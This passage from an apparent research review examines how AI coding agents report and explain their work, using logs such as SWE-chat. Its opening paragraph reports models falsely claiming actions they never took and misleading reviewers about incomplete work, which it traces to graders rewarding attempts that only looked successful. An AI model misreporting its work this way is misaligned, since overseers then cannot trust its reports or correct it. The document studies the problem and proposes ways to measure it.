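Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 Transluce investigation, which found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model also claimed to have taken actions it never took. They report that OpenAI attributed these false claims to training in which graders had rewarded attempts that only looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The old and new tests differ too much to tell whether the training reduced the original problem, but it did not make the models' reports on long review tasks reliable.

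### Looking for reasons in the logs

These studies provide much more evidence about what agents did than about why they did it, and almost all of it comes from coding. Three of the studies use SWE-chat, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among three independent samples would be. The developers recorded in SWE-chat volunteered for logging and work on public projects, and sessions they abandoned may have left no log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for logs of other kinds of computer work, but one candidate collection recorded only actions and screen positions, without anything the agent had written.

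Even a complete tool log seldom contains the agent's reasoning. Only 11.5% of the SWE-chat sessions include any separate reasoning text, and in those the typical entry is 40 characters long, which suggests it is a summary.

SWE-chat could still be used to study how agents explain past decisions, though nobody appears to have tried. Researchers could search its 63,000 prompts for questions about why an agent did something earlier in the session. They would include every such question, even if the user didn't dispute the answer, so that invented reasons the user missed were as likely to be selected as obvious ones. Annotators would then read everything recorded up to the decision and label the agent's reason as stated, inferable or unsupported, the same labels proposed earlier for automatic checkers. A second group could judge whether the confidence of the agent's wording matched the evidence.

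Such a study would measure record support under ordinary conditions, where the agent often still has the earlier conversation. Its results would probably be better than a June agent could achieve after compaction and losing its earlier reasoning. It could not measure causal faithfulness in the same way, because nobody can rerun the decisions without the original working environments, and the transcripts do not contain enough to restore them, as Yang and colleagues point out about their own cases.
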